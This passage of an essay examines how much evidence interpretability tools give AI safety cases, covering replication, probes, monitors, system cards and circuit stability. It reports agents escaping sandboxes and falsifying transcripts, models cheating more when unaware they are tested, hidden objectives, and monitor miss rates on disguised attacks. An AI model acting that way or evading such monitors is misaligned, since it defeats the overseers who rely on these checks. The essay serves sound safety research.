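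The main precedent for these rules is MIAME, a biology standard that sets out the minimum information researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. It is a good model for disclosure rules, because requiring researchers to report their templates, test sets and models doesn't prevent anyone from trying a new method. Minimum scores are riskier. If journals required an overlap of at least 0.8 between circuits, researchers might favour methods that return the same circuit every time over methods that return a more faithful one.

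Checklists can also falsely reassure people, especially those outside the field who see only that a study passed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't guarantee quality. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. These warnings are sensible, but they depend on readers looking beyond whether a study passed. Publishing the failures and untested cases next to the overall result would make that easier.

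The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is largely correct. Méloux and colleagues call an overlap threshold of 0.8 a "tentative suggestion" and ask for a wider discussion. Mechanistic Validity avoids overall scores because a validity of 0.73 would imply more precision than the evidence supports, but its tiers still need cut-offs, such as how much of the behaviour a circuit must reproduce. A less arbitrary approach is to base the threshold on how the claim will be used. A developer who can tolerate a failure on one input in a thousand can calculate from that rate how many independent tests are needed, but no similar calculation produces an overlap threshold of 0.8.

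### Who repeats the experiments?

Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety papers, ran a fellowship to do this work in summer 2026. It found, for example, that Google's results on monitoring models' written reasoning still held for newer models such as GPT-5.5.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lays out a plan for a replication team. The team would rebuild each experiment from the description in the original paper, since running the original code mostly reproduces the original numbers, including any effects of bugs. It would then check whether the result is specific to one model family and whether the baselines were fair. If a replication failed for unknown reasons, the team would report what it had tried without declaring the paper wrong, because the mistake could be in the replication.

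The plan favours papers that are influential, that other research depends on, and that seem unlikely to replicate or generalize. Cost and recency also affect the choice. Selecting papers this way is good for finding problems, but their failure rate would probably overstate the rate in the whole field.

Some readers of the plan doubted that the field needs such a team. They argued that AI companies probably test safety methods before adopting them, and that important findings already attract scrutiny. The plan's author replied that outsiders don't see the companies' results, and that waiting until a finding is widely used lets other research build on a mistake. When asked for an example, the author named a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, whose authors later said parts of the write-up had been misleading. The example shows that influential papers can mislead, but it doesn't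 show how much work an early replication would have saved.

Second Look Research has also proposed rerunning selected safety experiments whenever a new frontier model comes out. A part-time undergraduate would run them overnight using code from earlier replications, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper, and a more experienced researcher would read the results before publication. The group planned a small pilot for autumn 2026. Reruns could show that a finding no longer holds for newer models, which a single replication can't do. However, newer models may have been trained on the original paper and recognize the experiment.

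The biggest obstacle is that replication takes skill and time but rarely leads to a prominent publication. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing people's reviews and replications will help their careers, but their platform had no users yet, so this is untested. The replication plan relies on fellowships and eventually full-time jobs instead of bounties, because even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing alone. Paying people directly seems more likely to work than public profiles, at least until employers treat a record of replications as a qualification.

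More funding would not give outside researchers the access that some replications require. They can repeat a behavioural experiment on any model they can prompt, but they need the model's activations to find a circuit or train a probe. For the most capable closed models, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can check whether a mechanistic finding still holds after an update.

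## What can a safety case take from interpretability evidence?

A developer who wants to rely on a mechanistic finding has to fit it into a safety case, which has four parts. For a coding assistant, they might be:

- Claim: the assistant gives attackers little useful help.
- Argument: the model refuses most requests for help with cyberattacks, and a monitor stops most of the answers it does give.
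- Evidence: refusal rates on test requests, and the monitor's error rates.
- Stated doubts: attackers may disguise their requests in ways that the tests didn't include.

The argument in a safety case generalizes from the requests that researchers tested to the ones that users will type. Safety engineers call stated doubts about the case "defeaters", and a good safety case either answers each one or marks it as unresolved.

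In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when independent people can't repeat the check or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

### Four roles for internal evidence

The amount of data that interpretability evidence needs depends on what else in the safety case would catch a mistake. If the evidence is the main proof, nothing else would, so the tests have to cover every kind of input in the claim. They also have to be run on the exact model in use, with enough inputs to show that the failure rate is one the developer can tolerate.

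Interpretability evidence can be less accurate if it is one of several supports for a safety case, but researchers need to know how often it fails together with the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text misses 10% of attacks and a probe misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the probe misses half of the attacks that get past the text monitor, 5% get past both. To measure this overlap, researchers have to run the probe on attacks that the text monitor missed. They need 96 such attacks to estimate the probe's miss rate on them to within ten percentage points. Because the text monitor misses only 10% of attacks, getting 96 misses takes about 960 attacks in total.

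A third role is as a monitor with a measured error rate. Measuring that rate requires plenty of harmless traffic and a labelled set of harmful inputs, in every common format. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in staged scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one response in 100,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each deceptive response it caught. Developers could use it to trigger a second check, but few would let it shut anything down.

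Interpretability needs the least data when people use it only to suggest what to test next. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a round-up of research papers, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, helped trace this to malformed fine-tuning data. Even an unreliable tool's explanation of one odd response is enough here, because people can then inspect the training data directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise checked their findings from the audit with independent methods.

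### Why claims of absence need the most data

The claim that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to support than the claim that it can write malware, which a single working example proves. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't support a claim of absence at all, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. They think such claims need evidence from inside the model, but interpretability isn't mature enough to provide it alone.

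Finding nothing inside a model is informative only if the search would probably have found a hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit detects 90% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the audit detects only half of hidden objectives, the chance falls only to about 5.3%.

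Measuring an audit's detection rate requires models known to have hidden objectives. To show at 95% confidence that the audit detects at least 90% of them, researchers would have to test 29 independent models and find the objective in every one. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Showing a 99.9% detection rate at the same confidence level would take 2,995 models without a miss.

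Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents equipped with NLAs did better than agents without them at working out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one model, however many prompts were run on it, and success on one model is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%. Researchers also have to build these test models themselves, and nobody knows how closely the test models resemble one that picked up a hidden objective in ordinary training.

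### What companies' safety documents rest on

Anthropic has published more evidence from its models' internals than any other developer. The alignment chapter of its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has separate sections for "Primary behavioral evidence" and "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. The white-box section takes up about 30 of the document's 244 pages and covers monitoring of activations on training transcripts, cases where the model covered up wrongdoing, and signs that the model recognized a test without saying so.

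Some of these analyses used an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, the company trained it on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from late in training. A feature in this SAE can help explain a particular action, but the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the concept could be in another layer.

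Anthropic gave white-box analyses a more limited role in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). They take up about four pages in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they serve mainly as a check on the behavioural results. Anthropic also changed its description of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing behavioural evidence from recent disclosures about models in cybersecurity evaluations.

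For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic published the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for this awareness, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

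cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because a reader who wants to correct the behavioural results needs the size and direction of the effect as well as the share of tests affected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards regularly, agrees that the risk is still "low" but complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then sets its risk ratings by feel. Without a stated argument from evidence to rating, outsiders can't tell how much weight the internal evidence carried.

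Interpretability can also improve a behavioural test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score in one evaluation rose from 0% to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from its activations. This kind of experiment needs a control with random directions, because any disturbance might make a model behave worse. The evidence is still behavioural, but it comes from conditions closer to those in which the model treats its actions as real.

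In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so in a safety case they belong with the supporting evidence.

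Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring progress on them. The company's clearest public example is the probes it uses on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers published miss rates for several kinds of attack, which makes this evidence much easier to use in a safety case than a list of interesting features. Anthropic has described a similar combination of probes and a text classifier, according to the January 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

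Investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI appear to have relied on evidence other than interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at the company escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face. Investigators from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in either METR's report or OpenAI's own. Their absence doesn't prove that nobody looked inside the model, but neither report's conclusions appear to rest on internal evidence.

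OpenAI concluded that its monitor for written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. The incident therefore supports turning on existing monitors more than it supports relying on probes. The case for probes could become stronger if models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

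### Filing an explanation under the EU AI Act

Interpretability could serve as the main evidence in some cases under the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems have to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include a description of "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the measures that help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role.

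None of these provisions mentions circuits. Seth and Sankarapu add that Article 14, which requires that human overseers can correctly interpret a system's output, sets no accuracy threshold and specifies no method of checking. A picture showing which words a model attended to might technically satisfy it. A circuit would seem a more serious explanation, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would submit the same circuit.

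Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices an analyst has to make. Every option came from published software or research, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one way of scoring connections crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score. The remaining 7,561 produced a result.

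A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation. The main version gave the part of the model that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5% and contradicts the first, though both describe the same model doing the same task.

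The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

flip rate ≈ 1 − sum of (share of each statement)².

The flip rate was 73.2%. It would have been 88.9% if all nine possible statements had been equally common. The table shows how the flip rate changes if all analysts agree on one of the seven choices.

| Choice that analysts agree on | Options planned | Remaining flip rate |
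|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to score connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Fixing the seed, which determined the prompts the analyst drew, reduced the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same metric reduced it by 13.8 points. More prompts of the same kind would therefore have done little to make the analysts agree. The prompt variant also had little effect, but Mahale tried only two variants, both for IOI, so the result doesn't show that wording is unimportant in general.

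Mahale proposes a test for deciding whether an explanation is stable enough to file:

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance.

With tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the most common statement would need a share of 95%, 90% or 80%. The IOI statement's share is 41.1%, so it fails all three. Mahale also tried versions with more and less detail, and versions written for people affected by a decision. The best of these had only two possible statements, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%.

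The headline figure of 73.2% probably overstates how much real filings would differ. A third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on about half of the examples, no better than guessing between two names. A competent analyst would be unlikely to file one. One metric accepted nearly all of its circuits, while the other three rejected 63% to 78% of theirs, so more than half of the surviving circuits came from the first metric.

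Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement, because they ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real about the model, but more than a quarter of the pairs still differed in which layers mattered most.

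Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can be drawn from the same mechanism, in which case disagreement about layers might not matter much. Mahale checked this by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Weak circuits close to guessing would be expected to disagree, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and made their few errors mostly on different examples.

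A statement can pass the test without being true or useful. All circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the same statement, so an analyst who used only these sizes would pass with 100% agreement. Random circuits of these sizes also always produce a single statement, because they touch every part of the model. The test is still a useful requirement alongside evidence that the circuit is faithful. It would require analysts to list the defensible choices, publish the rule that turns a circuit into a statement, and report how often the choices lead to the same statement.

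The study covers one small model and one task. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a repeat with Pythia-160M but had not run it. Larger models have more parts, so their explanations could vary more or less than GPT-2's. However, researchers have studied this task more than any other, and GPT-2 is one of the smallest models available. Anyone who submits a circuit as evidence about a much larger system should have to show that it is more stable than the GPT-2 explanations in this study.

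### Do behavioural tests do any better?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that interpretability is urgent, and some researchers see it as the only reliable way to detect a deceptive AI system. They argue that a deceptive model can easily produce the right outputs, but that faking its activations would be much harder. Nanda once agreed but now expects that interpretability won't reliably find deception in superintelligent systems. Current tools miss features and leave part of each model's behaviour unexplained, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check them against. A capable model might also learn to make its internals harder to read.

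Nanda makes the same criticism of behavioural methods, and thinks people who reject them as unreliable are holding interpretability to a lower standard. The practical conclusion is to use both. A probe that takes little compute can run on everything and trigger a more demanding check when it fires. The probe doesn't have to be more accurate than a text monitor, as long as it catches some of what the monitor misses. Nanda is also more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. These are predictions about future research, and Nanda allows that large numbers of AI researchers could prove them wrong.

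Behavioural tests have a sampling problem of their own, because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from a single task. But if they are representative, running more tests that the model recognizes would give a more precise estimate of how often it cheats when it recognizes a test, which may be far below how often it cheats otherwise.

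Internal evidence can help measure the gap between tests and real use. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, according to NLAs, Claude was treating 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as an evaluation, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. NLAs could be wrong about individual cases, but a difference this large suggests that the benchmark isn't a representative sample of how people use the model.

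Monitoring real use avoids that difference but counts only the bad behaviour the monitor catches. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the monitor missed half of these cases, the true rate would be twice the measured rate. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by planting known cases among the real ones, though planted cases may be easier to catch than those a model produces by itself.

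*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues from a regulator's perspective that an audit must meet eight requirements. Experts in the field where the AI system will be used, such as medicine, first define the safety property. Technical auditors then find and validate the relevant circuits. They explain their findings in terms the experts understand and estimate how much the explanation covers. If they correct a fault, they check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

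According to the paper, current methods fail two of these requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with a measured coverage. The second is closely related to the question of sample size. An explanation that covers 90% of a model's decisions could still miss every dangerous one, so an auditor would need to know the coverage for safety-relevant inputs as well as the average. Mahale's results suggest that finding circuits automatically is a problem even in a small model, since automatic searches returned circuits that led to contradictory explanations.

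### A draft claim that rests on a probe

The probes for cyberattack requests are a good test of what a safety case can already support, because Kramár and colleagues published error rates for several kinds of input. Suppose a developer drafts this claim:

"On the version of the model in use, the probe will flag at least 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks and at most 2% of harmless requests."

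The argument is that a flagged request goes to a second check, which stops the attack. The table lists the evidence the first step would need and compares it with published results for the probe that averages scores within short windows of text. The required numbers assume that requests are independent.

| Evidence needed | Rough amount | What published work supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, short and long | A few thousand of each | Within the limit: 0.7% and 1.2% flagged |
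| Short attacks | 1,100, if about 8.6% are missed | Just within the limit: 8.6% missed |
| Long attacks | 63, with at most two missed | Within the limit: 3.0% missed |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Enough to show under 10% missed | Over the limit: 26% missed |
| Disguised attacks | Enough to show under 10% missed | Over the limit: 42% missed |
| Attempts by people who know about the probe | Several teams, using different methods | Partial: the disguised attacks |
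| A repeat after each model update | The same amounts again | Only the developer can run it |
| A repeat by outsiders with their own attacks | The same amounts again | Needs access to the model's activations |

The short attacks need a much larger sample than the long ones because the probe's miss rate on them is so close to the 10% limit. If the probe missed 8.6% of attacks in a test, the test would need about 1,100 attacks to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%. A better probe would need fewer test cases, so improving it could take less work than collecting more attacks.

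The draft claim fails on disguised and multi-turn attacks, and no amount of extra data on other kinds of attack would fix this. The developer could restrict the claim to undisguised requests made in a single message. The safety case would then have to list disguised and multi-turn attacks as doubts or cover them with a different safeguard.

Reporting one average for all attacks would be a mistake, because attackers choose which kind to use. Suppose every attack is either short or disguised. If 10% are disguised, the probe misses

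0.9 × 8.6% + 0.1 × 42% ≈ 12%.

If attackers learn that disguise works and use it 80% of the time, the probe misses about 35% of attacks, although neither the probe nor the model has changed. The safety case should therefore give a miss rate for each kind of attack and rely on the highest rate among the kinds an attacker could easily use.

If the probe had to detect "attempts by the model to deceive its users" instead of "requests for help with cyberattacks", the developer would still have plenty of harmless conversations, but no large set of confirmed deceptions from ordinary use. Researchers would have to train or instruct models to deceive, then argue that real deception looks similar inside the model. The probe's measured miss rate would apply only to the staged cases. The developer could still use the probe to choose conversations for closer review, but its failure to flag a conversation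 would be weak evidence that the model was honest.
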